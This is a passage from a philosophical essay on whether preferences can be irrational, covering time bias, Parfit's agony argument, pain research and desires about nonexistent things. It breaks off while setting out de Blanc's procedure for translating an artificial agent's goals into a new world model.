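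Callender also uses the distinction to challenge the principle of non-arbitrariness. According to Smartt's summary, the principle is supposed to apply only to pure time preferences, but we can't tell whether any real person has one. Someone who wants a free donut today rather than next week may think next week's donut is less certain, or may dislike waiting. We can describe an imaginary person who has no such motives, but that person is so unlike us that we can learn little about our own preferences from a rule about theirs. Callender concludes that we have grounds to reject the principle.

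Smartt makes two replies. One is that impure preferences can also be arbitrary. Sullivan says that people can be wrongly sensitive to a difference either by responding to something completely irrelevant or by giving a relevant consideration too much weight. Someone who wants the donut today because waiting is unpleasant has a relevant reason. But Smartt thinks their preference is still arbitrary if they exaggerate how unpleasant the wait will be, or how much this matters compared with everything else.

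Smartt's reply covers two mistakes. One is expecting the wait to be worse than it will be, which is a false belief and so something Hume already allowed us to criticise. The other is predicting the wait accurately but still giving it too much weight, which involves no false belief about the wait. To criticise this second mistake, we need to know how much weight the wait deserves, and a subjectivist will say that depends on how much the person minds waiting. So the part of Smartt's reply that goes beyond Hume can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept an objective standard.

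Smartt's other reply is more convincing. It may be hard to discover exactly what someone prefers, but this doesn't show that no rules apply to their preferences. Smartt borrows Dreier's point that there is a fact about what Maurice prefers. Likewise, if someone cares about a date for its own sake, the principle applies to them even if nobody can find this out. In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene also denies that the case against caring about time depends on whether pure preferences exist.

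Callender's challenge therefore does little to defend Garfield, because we already know what he prefers and why. It does give us a reason to be careful about accusing a real person of being like him.

### Preferring pleasures soon and pains in the past

Real people seem to care about timing in two other ways. Most want good things to happen soon and bad things to happen later, which philosophers call near bias. Most also prefer their pains to be over, which philosophers call future bias. The argument against Garfield still appears to work if we replace "the date of an experience" with "how soon an experience will happen" or "whether an experience is past".

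Parfit tries to separate near bias from more obviously arbitrary preferences by imagining a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain starting in thirteen months over two weeks of pain starting in eleven, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Parfit finds it hard to believe that a pain could matter half as much because it will come after 53 weeks rather than 52. Ordinary near bias is less open to criticism because it has no such sudden drop. But this doesn't help much if we accept Sullivan's principle. If distance in time gives no reason to care less, a gradual decline is also arbitrary, even though each step is small.

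Some near bias has a structural fault too. Callender uses the example of a choice between $100 now and $110 in a week. Suppose Ana halves the value of a reward for every week of delay. She takes the $100, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her. If we delay both payments by a week, she compares $50 with $27.50 and still prefers the smaller sum. Ben halves the value of any reward that isn't immediate, however long the delay. He also takes the $100 now. But if we delay both payments by a week, he compares $50 with $55 and prefers the larger sum. If he keeps discounting this way, he will want the $100 again when the week is up, and someone could charge him to switch.

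The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that only people who discount by a constant proportion, as Ana does, are sure to avoid such reversals. Ana's consistency doesn't make her sensible, since she gives a pain a year away less than a trillionth of the weight of the same pain today. As with Garfield, anyone who calls her irrational for discounting has to rely on something like the argument from arbitrariness.

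Her best defence may be that distance in time usually goes with something that does matter. Parfit and others have suggested that people may care less about their distant future selves because those selves will share fewer of their memories, values and plans. Podgorski tests this with a man called Jekyll, who needs a painful one-hour operation next week. Jekyll also has to take a pill that will remove his memories and change his personality for a day. If he has the operation while the pill is working, it will last two hours. The man on the operating table would have little in common with Jekyll as he is now, so on this view Jekyll might reasonably prefer the two hours. Podgorski thinks he should clearly choose the one hour, which seems right. Changes in memory and character may affect which projects a person has reason to pursue, but they don't make the person's pain matter less.

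Latham and colleagues, in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, describe a patient who wakes in hospital and can't remember whether she has just had a painful operation or is about to have one. Studies suggest that most people would prefer to have had the operation already, even if it was much more painful than the one to come. Many philosophers think that near bias is irrational but that this preference, an example of future bias, is not. They usually justify treating the two biases differently by saying that the past differs from the future in some deep way, whereas next week and next year are both in the future.

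Critics have looked for an argument against future bias, such as preferring pains to be past, that doesn't assume that all timing is irrelevant. Some claimed that people have this bias only about their own pains, or only about pleasures and pains and not other goods, and that these differences shouldn't matter. But Latham and colleagues report that recent experiments found neither pattern. Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, argues instead from how people trade pleasures and pains against other things. Dougherty thinks that if avoiding an hour of pain is worth a certain amount of another good to the patient, rationality requires her to keep that rate of exchange whether the hour is past or future.

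The patient might answer that there is no use in caring about a pain she can no longer prevent. That would be a good reason to worry about future pains rather than past ones, but it doesn't explain her preference in the hospital, where she can't change either operation. If she has no better answer, she can keep her preference by denying that preferences need reasons, or by counting the preference itself as a reason. But then she can't call Garfield irrational for being relieved that his childhood accident happened on a Tuesday.

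## Avoiding pain and liking ice cream: preferences that rest on felt states

Garfield has odd views about which day a pain should fall on, but he agrees with everyone else that pain is worth avoiding. Many people would say that this preference can't be arbitrary, because pain is a real physical state and not a matter of opinion. The same argument might apply to a liking for chocolate ice cream, which depends on real events in the mouth and the brain. Whether the argument works in either case depends on what it means for a preference to rest on a physical state.

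### What a physical basis could be

It could mean that having the preference consists in being in a certain brain state. That is presumably true of every human preference, including Garfield's, so it can't show that some preferences are better than others.

It could also mean that the body causes the preference, as a lack of water makes people want to drink. But a bodily cause explains a preference without counting in its favour. A brain tumour could cause the radio man's urge just as directly, and nobody would think better of the urge for that reason.

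Finally, a preference can be *about* a felt state. Someone with a headache wants it to stop hurting, and someone choosing a dessert usually wants a pleasant taste. Many preferences are about something else. The football supporter wants her club to win, not just to feel pleased, and a dying parent may want a child to do well in years the parent will never see. So if a physical basis sets some preferences apart, it must be because they are about felt states. Being about a felt state isn't enough to make a preference reasonable, since Garfield's preference is about pain too. But people can cite the felt state when a critic asks why they prefer one thing to another.

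### Chocolate or vanilla

In *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, Heathwood discusses a customer choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. She thinks about it, finds that she is in the mood for chocolate, orders it and enjoys it. Almost nobody believes that chocolate is simply the better taste and that people who prefer vanilla are mistaken.

But Nina's distinction isn't arbitrary. As Podgorski said of such cases, liking one taste more is a good reason to prefer it. Her brother likes vanilla more, so he has a reason to choose vanilla. Nina's preference is still contingent, and she may have no further reason for liking chocolate, but neither fact is much of a criticism. She would be closer to Garfield if she insisted on chocolate while knowing that she would enjoy vanilla more, and could give no other reason for her choice.

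Subjectivists and objectivists can agree about all this and still disagree about where Nina's reason comes from. A subjectivist says it comes from her preference. Sobel challenges objectivists like Parfit and Scanlon to explain it another way. Their natural reply is that she will enjoy the chocolate, and enjoyment is good for her. On this view, her wanting chocolate is only a sign that she will enjoy it.

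Sobel then asks what enjoyment is. It might be a distinctive feeling, like pins and needles, but then someone could have the feeling and not like it. Such a person would surprise us, but it is hard to say what mistake they would be making, or why they should seek out a feeling they don't like. Heathwood adds that basking in the sun, gulping lemonade and solving a sudoku are all enjoyable, yet no single feeling seems to accompany all of them. A perfume can also become sickening even if it smells the same, because the person wearing it has stopped wanting to smell it.

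Perhaps an experience is enjoyable because the person having it likes it, or wants to be having it. If so, the objectivist's explanation of Nina's reason seems to depend on desire after all.

Scanlon agrees that people enjoy an experience only if they want it while they are having it. But he says that this desire changes the experience, and that the quality of the whole experience provides the reason. Sobel objects with a dilemma. Suppose liking the chocolate adds a warm glow to the taste. If the glow provides a reason only when Nina likes the glow, then two people could feel exactly the same glow and only one would have a reason to seek it, so the glow can't be the source of the reason. If it provides a reason whether or not she likes it, she could have a reason to seek a feeling she dislikes.

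Heathwood accepts that enjoyment involves desire but denies that this helps subjectivists. Enjoying chocolate consists of tasting it and wanting, at that moment, to be tasting it. The reason to eat it comes from the tasting and the desire together. Heathwood compares this with knowledge. If knowledge is good for people, Nina has a reason to read a newspaper article that would teach her something. Truth is part of knowledge, but it doesn't follow that she has a reason to make just any statement true. Similarly, desire can be part of enjoyment without providing reasons by itself. Nothing justifies wanting the taste of chocolate rather than vanilla, but that doesn't matter if the reason comes from enjoyment, which Heathwood thinks is a good state to be in.

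This shows that an objectivist can consistently explain enjoyment in terms of desire, but it doesn't explain why the combination is good. If we replaced the taste of chocolate with any other taste that Nina wanted as much, she would be just as well off. If we removed the desire, nothing of value would be left. A subjectivist would expect this, if the value comes from her desire. The ice cream example can't settle the dispute, because both sides give the same advice to someone who wants to enjoy her dessert, and different advice only to people who don't care how they will feel later.

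### Parfit's agony argument

*Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer 2020) describes a young mountaineer who walks along the edges of cliffs without a rope and jumps from rock to rock. If he falls, he may be in terrible pain and spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. He knows this and doesn't care at all, yet he seems to have a reason to be careful.

Parfit builds an argument against subjectivism on people like this in *On What Matters* (2011). Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, takes it to be Parfit's favourite. It runs roughly as follows:

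1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid being in agony in the future.
2. According to subjectivists, a person's reasons depend on what the person wants now, or would want now after careful and informed thought.
3. Even after such thought, a person might want nothing that avoiding future agony would help to bring about.
4. So subjectivists must say that this person has no reason to avoid future agony.
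5. So subjectivism is false.

Subjectivists can say that the mountaineer will have a reason to stop the pain once he is in it, because he will then want it to stop. They have more difficulty explaining why he has a reason today to avoid the pain. Sobel points out that this objection is harder to dismiss than the usual one about morality. Many subjectivists accept that someone who cares nothing for others has no reason to be decent, but few want to say that someone has no reason to avoid agony.

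Sobel accepts that the mountaineer has a reason today to use a rope, but denies that subjectivists must look only at present desires. They can adopt what Sobel calls the Reasons Transfer Principle: if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to make it easier to get. The mountaineer will have a reason to be free of pain, so he already has a reason to use a rope.

The principle applies to him whether he likes it or not, so it may look objectivist. Sobel compares it with the rule that people should take the means to their ends. Neither rule specifies what anyone should want. Transitivity also rules out some sets of preferences, and subjectivists have always felt free to accept it. If Parfit still refused to call the resulting view subjectivism, Sobel would concede the label. All reasons would still ultimately come from attitudes that people have no reason to have.

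Heathwood thinks the question is about more than terminology. One of the main arguments for subjectivism is that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it, at least after careful thought. But the mountaineer might think carefully and still not be motivated to use a rope. If he has a reason to use one regardless of whether he cares or could be made to care, that sounds like objectivism.

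Sobel replies that subjectivists should give up this requirement anyway. On the versions of the theory that Sobel thinks best, a person's reasons depend on what their fully informed self would want their actual self to do. An ignorant person may then have a reason to read up on a subject, even though they may not feel like it and their fully informed self would have no motive to read about what they already know. This seems a fair reply, though it leaves subjectivists with one less argument for their view.

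### Do future desires count now?

Shemmer is also a subjectivist, but rejects Sobel's principle. Sobel defends it by saying that people who follow it serve their own concerns. Shemmer finds this circular, because the dispute is about whether future concerns count today. Sobel also argues that the mountaineer now and the mountaineer in hospital are the same person, so it would be arbitrary to consult only his present desires. Shemmer replies that my birthday in ten years will also be mine, but that is no reason to celebrate it today.

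The principle also seems to demand too much. Imagine a scholar who will one day lose all her intellectual interests and live only to make money. She doesn't disapprove of that life, but it doesn't appeal to her now. Sobel's principle appears to give her a reason to start working towards her future fortune. Sobel admits that cases where people's present values oppose their future ones need more discussion.

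Sobel notes that a narrower principle, covering only agony, would be enough to defeat Parfit's argument. But a subjectivist who adopted it would have to explain why future agony counts today when a future love of money doesn't. The obvious explanation is Parfit's own view that agony is worth avoiding whatever anyone wants now.

Other subjectivists reject Parfit's first premise. According to Shemmer, Street thinks that future agony gives people a reason today only if they care today about avoiding it, or about something else that it would spoil. On this view, people wrongly assume that the reason applies to everyone because nearly everyone does care. Shemmer agrees that all reasons come from present desires, but thinks this explanation is incomplete, because people often believe that they should protect their future health even when they have much stronger desires to do something else.

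Shemmer's explanation is that people misjudge what they care about, especially when they face temptation or pressure from others. For example, Ilya, who is 20, is about to go on a road trip with friends. He expects them to urge him to drive faster, and he knows this will make a crash seem less important to him than it is. So he decides in advance to give his future reasons a lot of weight, and to keep to this policy even if he has hours at the wheel to reconsider it. Shemmer compares the policy to a constitution that only a two-thirds majority can change, because Ilya's present desires can override it only if they are strong enough.

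This is a good account of Ilya, who cares about his future and may lose sight of that, but it doesn't help with the mountaineer if he really doesn't care about his future. Shemmer thinks that future pain may then give him no present reason to avoid it, and that we don't usually regard people who weigh the future differently as irrational. That is plausible for someone who saves too little for retirement, but much harder to believe of someone who could prevent hours of agony by picking up a rope.

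In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith argues that subjectivists can accept Parfit's first premise without adding a special principle about the future. Parfit assumes that subjectivists can't say every rational person wants to avoid agony, because their theory doesn't list any aims that everyone must have. Smith replies that a claim can follow from a theory without being one of its starting points. He begins with a rational person's capacities to form beliefs on good evidence and to fulfill desires. These can conflict, as when people believe something because they wish it were true. Smith argues that they fit together fully only in someone who has a strong desire not to interfere with either capacity, in themselves or anyone else, now or later. Agony stops people from thinking and acting well, so a fully rational person would want to avoid it. On Smith's theory, this gives everyone a reason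 to avoid it.

Even if each step works, the argument seems to give the wrong reason for avoiding agony. On this argument, agony is bad because it interferes with thinking and acting, but most people want to avoid pain because of how it feels. A drug that left the mountaineer calmly unable to think for an hour would then be as bad as an hour of agony that did the same. Smith also suggests that agony differs from ordinary pain because it interferes with these capacities, so the argument gives no reason to avoid a long, dull toothache that lets a person keep working.

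### The sensation and the minding

Parfit's view of what makes pain bad is surprisingly close to the subjectivist's. Sobel reports that, for Parfit, pain is bad because one dislikes the sensation, not because the sensation is bad in itself, and no one has a reason to dislike it. Some people can't bear the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard and others don't mind it, and on Parfit's view neither group is making a mistake.

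This causes trouble for another of Parfit's arguments. Parfit complains that theories that derive reasons from desires are "built on sand", because they ultimately rest on desires that people have no reason to have. But people have no reason to have their dislikes either, and Parfit thinks these help to create reasons. Parfit argues that dislikes are not desires, because desires can be about the future and can be fulfilled, while people can dislike only sensations they are having now, and a dislike can't be fulfilled. Sobel replies that this shows only that dislikes differ from some desires. Even if dislikes aren't desires at all, they are still attitudes for or against something, and subjectivists can say that reasons come from such attitudes.

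If pain is bad because we dislike it, it should be possible to have the sensation without minding it. A rare condition called pain asymbolia seems to be an example. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* traces it to a patient whom Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described in 1928. She could tell sharp objects from dull ones but didn't find being hurt unpleasant. Doctors have reported only about 30 cases since. In 1988, Berthier and colleagues described six patients who could recognise pain but hardly reacted to it. According to *Pain suffering and the self*, they didn't pull away from painful stimuli and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves.

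These patients may have lost more than their dislike of pain. All six also failed to react to threatening gestures, and five ignored verbal threats. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* treats the condition as a kind of detachment, in which the patient's own pain no longer seems to matter to them. If that is right, the patients may have stopped caring about their bodies, and their pain may still have all its usual components.

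Pierre Rainville and colleagues studied healthy people instead, in *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997). According to *Hypnosis and pain research (hypnotic analgesia research)*, they chose participants who were highly responsive to hypnosis and placed the participants' hands in water at either 35°C, which feels neutral, or 47°C, which hurts. While the participants were hypnotised, the researchers suggested that the pain would feel more or less unpleasant. The suggestions changed how unpleasant people said the pain was, but not how intense they said it was. Brain scans showed a matching change in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep in the front of the brain, but no significant change in the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives touch signals from the body.

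Rainville (1998), in *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation and Pain*, describes a companion experiment with hypnotic suggestions about the pain's intensity. When people felt the pain as weaker, they also found it less unpleasant, and this time the main change in brain activity was in the somatosensory cortex. So reducing the sensation seems to reduce the unpleasantness, but people can also find a pain less unpleasant when it feels just as strong.

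Minding pain involves more than the anterior cingulate cortex, as the case of a man known as Roger shows. An infection at the age of 28 destroyed 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex, 90% of his insula, which many researchers also link to the unpleasantness of pain, and all of his amygdala. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) had him hold a hand in water at 0°C on four separate days. He rated the pain's intensity on two days and its unpleasantness on the other two.

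Roger's ratings reached the top of the ten-point scale three times and 8.7 the fourth time. He kept his hand in the water for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. In warm water, his ratings stayed near zero. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the missing regions may help people control pain rather than produce the experience of it. They also point out that nobody has replicated the 1988 finding of asymbolia after damage to the insula, and that the damage in those patients often spread to neighbouring areas.

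Roger's case is evidence only about where in the brain unpleasantness arises. The hypnosis experiments are good evidence on whether unpleasantness can vary separately from intensity, though they rely on what people say after a suggestion about what they will feel. They also don't settle whether the unpleasantness people rated is their dislike of the sensation, as Parfit thinks, or a further part of how the pain feels.

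Liking something may also be separate from wanting it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge measures liking in rats by their facial expressions. Much like human babies, rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In work published in 1998, Berridge and Terry Robinson removed up to 99% of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, from parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and had to be fed by tube, but they still licked their lips at sugar. In 2003, Berridge and colleagues reported that mice with about 70% more dopamine than usual between their brain cells pursued a sweet reward more eagerly, but their faces showed no more liking for it.

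This supports Parfit's view that likings are not desires, as long as a desire is a state that moves an animal to act. It is awkward for Heathwood, who thinks that liking an experience is being aware of it and wanting it. Heathwood could reply that the rats still wanted the sugar on their tongues and had lost only the drive to go and get more. It is also unclear how much a rat's face reveals about what it enjoys. Sobel's version of subjectivism would still stand either way, because on his view liking can be a source of reasons even if it isn't a desire.

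### From a physical fact to a reason

Brain scans show that something real is going on when we are in pain, but we can't infer that a state is worth seeking or avoiding just because it is physical. Anyone looking at a blank sheet of paper has a sensation of white, which is as real and as dependent on the brain as pain is. Heathwood points out that most of us are indifferent to this sensation, and it would be strange to call it a good one to have.

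Heathwood describes a more general worry about reducing reasons to facts of this kind. A reason seems to push a person to act, but the fact that an act would lead to a certain result, taken as a plain description, seems as "inert" as the fact that snow is white. Desires look more promising because they do push people, though Quinn meant his radio man to show that being pushed isn't the same as having a reason.

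Hedonists, who think that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself, can reply that pain is a special case because, unlike a sensation of white, it feels bad. Anyone who has burnt a hand knows why pain is worth avoiding and doesn't need a further argument. Heathwood discusses a theory of this sort, which the philosopher Roger Crisp defends, on which enjoyable experiences share the quality of feeling good. If someone asks why a creature that doesn't care about such experiences should have them, the hedonist can say that they feel good. Heathwood prefers a different theory of pleasure but calls this reply "not unreasonable". The hedonist can likewise tell the mountaineer that the fall will hurt terribly, and that this is a reason to use a rope whether he cares now or not.

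Critics can object that "feels bad" has two meanings here. It might describe only a quality of the experience. Someone could then have an experience with that quality and not mind it, and we could still ask why they should avoid it. Or it might mean that the experience feels like something there is reason to avoid. That would answer the question, but only because the description already includes a claim about reasons.

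The hedonist's best response is that nobody can find an experience unpleasant without minding it to some degree. Patients with asymbolia are not a counterexample, because they seem not to find their pain unpleasant. If this is right, the hedonist need only add that when people mind a feeling for its own sake, this counts against having it. Hardly anyone would deny that, but it is a claim about reasons, and no brain scan could establish it. Subjectivists need a similar claim, that people's attitudes provide reasons, and Sobel accepts that this must be true even of people who don't endorse it.

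Sobel suggests that preferences about felt states are harder to criticise because people are unusually well informed about those states. The explanation, then, is not that the states are physical. A man who longs for pineapple but is wrong about how it tastes doesn't really long for *pineapple*. Once he tastes it, he knows exactly what he is liking or disliking. Hume allowed criticism of desires that rest on a false belief, and there is little room for one here. People can be wrong about how something will feel, but they can usually find out by trying it.

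This advantage doesn't extend to every preference that a feeling causes. If the smell of blue cheese makes a man feel sick, he has a good reason to sit at another table. He may also want his neighbours to stop eating it in their own homes, where he will never smell it. His nausea is real, but it doesn't support that preference, because he will feel no better if they stop.

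## Devotion to a god who does not exist: preferences about unreal things

People can usually find out how something tastes by trying it, so their preferences about tastes seldom rest on a mistake. Other preferences are much harder to check. Suppose Agnes's main aim is to please a god. She prays several times a day, fasts every week and gives away much of what she earns. If no such god exists, her preferences may seem arbitrary or illogical, although her wish to get rid of a headache would not.

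### Hume's exception and the garlic necklace

Hume's exception for passions that rest on a belief in something unreal seems to fit Agnes, though he blamed the belief rather than the passion. Hubin's example is someone who wants to wear a garlic necklace because of an irrational belief in vampires. This desire also requires a belief that the necklace gives some protection and, presumably, a desire to be safe. Someone who stops believing in vampires no longer has a use for the necklace but still wants to be safe just as much. So this kind of criticism applies only to derived desires, because only they depend on a belief about how to get something else.

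Agnes's desire to fast is derived, since she fasts because she thinks it pleases the god. Her desire to please the god may be derived too, if she cares about it only as a way to stay out of hell. But suppose she wants to please the god for its own sake. On Hubin's account, this basic desire isn't open to the same criticism as the fasting, because pleasing the god isn't a means to anything else she wants. Hume's wording might seem to count against both desires, since both assume that the god exists. Agnes is wrong about what she can achieve, and so about what to do, but this doesn't show that she was wrong to have the basic desire.

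Hubin also distinguishes between false and irrational beliefs, which Hume does not. Hubin says that a desire is not irrational merely because it rests on a false belief. If everyone Agnes trusts has told her about the god since she was small, and she has never come across evidence against it, her belief may be reasonable, and if so, her desire to fast is too. Someone who fears vampires in a modern city has less justification for the belief behind the fear.

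### Whose beliefs should we use?

Whether Agnes ought to go on fasting depends on what sort of judgement we are making. Hubin distinguishes two kinds, both of which start from the person's actual desires. A fully subjective evaluation also uses the person's actual beliefs, while a hybrid evaluation corrects those beliefs first.

Suppose a friend who wants only to make money on the stock market asks you for advice. She thinks Megamotors is a good investment, but you know its shares are about to crash. It would be perverse to tell her to buy Megamotors because she believes in it. She wants to know what will make money, not what she thinks will. Good advice here combines her goal with your knowledge, and Hubin regards this hybrid kind of evaluation as the typical sort of rational advice. Allan Gibbard would say that it concerns what is advisable rather than what is rational, but the distinction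 is the same.

Now suppose that Agnes has begun to doubt and gives the god only a 10% chance of existing. On some scale, she values pleasing it at 50 and a day of worship, in itself, at −3. Worship will please the god if it exists and otherwise achieve nothing. By her own beliefs, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is more than the 3 she loses by worshipping, so she should worship. An adviser who knows that the god does not exist replaces her 0.1 with 0. The expected benefit is then 0 × 50 = 0, and worship leaves her 3 worse off.

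Both calculations use Agnes's values, including the 50 she assigns to pleasing a god, and differ only in the probability that the god exists. Worship is worthwhile whenever that probability is above 3 ÷ 50, or 6%. A sceptical adviser who put it at 8% would still have to tell Agnes to carry on. The correction changes the advice only if the adviser has better grounds than Agnes for thinking that the god doesn't exist.

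Agnes's own beliefs could also count against worship. Suppose she thinks a rival god is just as likely to exist and would be as displeased by her worship as the first god would be pleased. If she cares equally about both, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 = 0, so worship is not worth the effort.

The calculation assumes that a large enough sacrifice could outweigh pleasing the god. Some believers might say that nothing else could make up for displeasing it. They would then violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, because no finite number could represent how much the god's favour matters to them. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the god existed would keep them fasting, whatever they had to give up. They would take the adviser's advice only if the probability were exactly zero, and few people can say they are that certain.

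### Desires that nothing could satisfy

Agnes's god doesn't exist, but it could have. Nothing could have satisfied the desire of the mathematician who wants to prove an unprovable conjecture. Given the mathematician's own beliefs, trying still makes sense, but corrected beliefs would leave nothing worth trying. Hubin adds that, given those original beliefs, the desire can even provide derived reasons. If the mathematician thinks a particular method will yield the proof, that is a reason to try it, although the belief is false as a matter of logic.

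Like the mathematician, Agnes could do nothing to satisfy her desire once her beliefs were corrected, since no prayer will please a god who doesn't exist. But if the god had existed and liked prayers, her desire would have given her a reason to pray. The mathematician's desire could never give a reason, judged by the facts, to take any step towards the proof. Hubin's defence of basic desires therefore covers Agnes's desire but not the mathematician's.

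Hubin finds an openly contradictory desire, that something should both happen and not happen, harder to defend than either of the previous cases, even by the person's own standards. If someone says they want it to rain on their garden at noon tomorrow and also not to rain there then, we can hardly picture what they want. They also obviously won't get it, although Hubin adds that this is a complaint about the desire's chances of being satisfied rather than about the desire itself.

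Some philosophers have argued that the idea of an all-powerful being is contradictory. If they are right, and Agnes's god is supposed to be all-powerful, her devotion is illogical in the same way as the mathematician's ambition. The argument wouldn't apply to a god with limited power, such as one who looks after a single river.

### Frustrated or cancelled?

It may seem obvious that a desire to please a nonexistent god fails, and this follows from the view that Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, describes as standard. On this view, to desire something is to desire that a certain proposition be true. The desire is satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated if it isn't. It isn't true that a god is pleased with Agnes, so her desire is frustrated.

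The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley think a desire can be cancelled, rather than satisfied or thwarted. A blog post about their work, *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), gives the example of a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. Santa doesn't have one, but it seems odd to call the child's desire thwarted. McDaniel and Bradley would say that the desire is conditional on Santa existing, and is cancelled because he doesn't. They compare it to a conditional bet. If two friends bet on a football match on the understanding that it will go ahead, and a storm prevents it, neither wins or loses.

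The post suggests telling the two apart by asking whether missing out is bad from the person's own point of view. Someone may want an ice cream later if they still feel like one. If the craving passes, they lose nothing by not having it. But someone who wants tea with sugar and finds no sugar has missed out on something they wanted.

By this test, the answer depends on what Agnes wants. She might want to please the god if there is one, in which case her desire is cancelled, or she might want there to be a god who is pleased with her, in which case it is frustrated. If she were heartbroken to learn that the god does not exist, that would suggest she had wanted the second.

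Shaw doubts that we need a third category and argues that people use "satisfied" in more than one sense. Tom wants to eat, loses his appetite, and eats anyway so as not to offend his host. What he wanted has come true, but it sounds wrong to say that the meal satisfied his hunger, because his hunger didn't end in the normal way, through eating. A pill that took away his appetite would not satisfy his hunger either. This explains Tom's case well, but it works less well for Santa, because the child may go on wanting Santa to have a nice Christmas. It fits Agnes if she loses her faith and stops caring about the god. Her devotion would then have ended without her getting what she wanted, as hunger does with a pill.

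The dispute about desires also does not affect one of Agnes's preferences. She prefers a world in which the god exists and is pleased with her to one in which it exists and is angry. McDaniel and Bradley accept that a conditional desire involves a ranking like this. Learning that the god does not exist gives her no reason to reverse the ranking, just as someone who knows that France has no king can consistently think that a wise king would be better than a foolish one.

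### Other kinds of unreal thing

Agnes's god is a supposed being, which people believe in although it doesn't exist. Nothing can satisfy a preference that requires such a being to do or feel something, but the preference can still guide choices as long as people think the being might exist. Preferences to avoid something are an exception, because someone who wears garlic so that no vampire will bite them does get what they want, though they would have got it without the garlic.

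People also have preferences about fictional characters, whom they know to be unreal. In the theatre, we want Othello not to kill Desdemona. Some philosophers doubt that this is a real desire. "Desire-Like Imagination" (Kind 2016) surveys the idea that it is instead a kind of imagining that resembles desire as ordinary imagining resembles belief. A reader of *The Hobbit* may have this attitude towards Bilbo's defeating the dragon Smaug, and it is satisfied if Bilbo wins in the story.

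*Imagination, Desire, and Rationality* (2015) argues that our preferences about fictional characters can be ordinary desires about what happens in the story. What happens in *Othello* is whatever is true in every world where someone tells the play as known fact. On either account, the story can satisfy or frustrate these preferences. Hume's exception doesn't apply, because the audience doesn't have to believe that Desdemona exists.

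It is less clear whether these preferences guide choices. According to Kind, some philosophers think that the special imaginings have no influence on behaviour, while others use them to explain why a child who imagines that her bed is a spaceship climbs onto it. If our wish for Desdemona to live is an ordinary desire, we might expect it to make us do something. *Imagination, Desire, and Rationality* points out that people may not act on a desire they can't satisfy, and Shakespeare settled Desdemona's fate long ago. A reader of an unfinished series can act on such a desire by writing to the author and asking for a character to live.

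*Numbers*, if they are unreal at all, are unreal in another way, since philosophers disagree about whether they exist. Most preferences that mention numbers are about something else. A woman who wants an even number of books on each shelf can get what she wants by moving a book, whether or not numbers exist. Hume's merchant wanted a total only to clear a debt. But someone could have a preference about a number itself, such as wanting the millionth decimal digit of pi to be a 7. That person has no choice to make about the digit, because either it is a 7 and could not have been anything else, or the desire is as impossible to satisfy as the mathematician's.

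*Money and nations* exist because people accept them, which is why they are sometimes called fictions. A banknote would be worth no more than its paper if nobody accepted it, but people's acceptance is enough to make it money. So a man who wants to be rich can become rich, and a movement that wants independence for its country can win it. Belief doesn't make a god exist in the same way. If everyone believed in Agnes's god, there would be many temples and priests, but the god still wouldn't exist and she couldn't please it.

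Hume's exception can't cover everything that doesn't exist at the moment, because future events don't exist yet and every choice depends on a preference about them. Agnes's wish to be rid of her headache, for example, is about how she will feel in half an hour, and she can satisfy it with an aspirin. The exception has to concern people who are wrong about what exists or will exist, such as parents who save for the education of a child they will never have.

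Finally, people care about *merely possible worlds*, meaning ways things could have gone but didn't. Maurice minded staying at home only when he could have gone mountaineering. The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous case involving two choices between gambles. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Together, these preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, at least if "nothing" is the same outcome in both choices.

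Taking a certain million over a gamble may not be irrational, because winning nothing is more painful when you could have had the million for certain. Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Counterfactual Desirability*, extend decision theory so that the value of what happens can depend on what could have happened. They show that someone with such preferences can still choose what is most desirable by their own lights. People can satisfy these preferences because they are partly about what actually happens. The preferences also guide choices, since taking the certain million avoids the regret.

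A preference about something unreal can therefore still be satisfiable and useful as a guide. Agnes's preference is neither, because her god would have to exist to be pleased, and people's belief in it can't bring it into existence.

### When the believer learns the truth

So far, the adviser has known that the god doesn't exist, but Agnes hasn't. Now suppose she finds out. Her beliefs are now correct, but her chief aim still involves a god she no longer believes in. The online forum LessWrong calls this an ontological crisis, in which someone's model of what exists changes and their motives no longer fit it. The forum's main human example is a believer who loses faith in God.

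The term comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which concerns machines with goals specified by their designers. An agent with a classical model of physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by how atoms move. If its designers replace that model with a quantum one in which atoms are not basic objects, the goal no longer specifies which states the agent should bring about. De Blanc looks for a systematic way to translate the goal into the new model.

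Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The agent has a utility function U that gives a number to each state in O₀, and it needs one for the states in O₁. De Blanc's procedure has five steps:

1. Write each model as a set of possible states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state.
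2. Look for a map φ that takes each new state to one or more old states, with a probability for each. Look also for a second map, φ⁻¹, that goes from old states to new ones.
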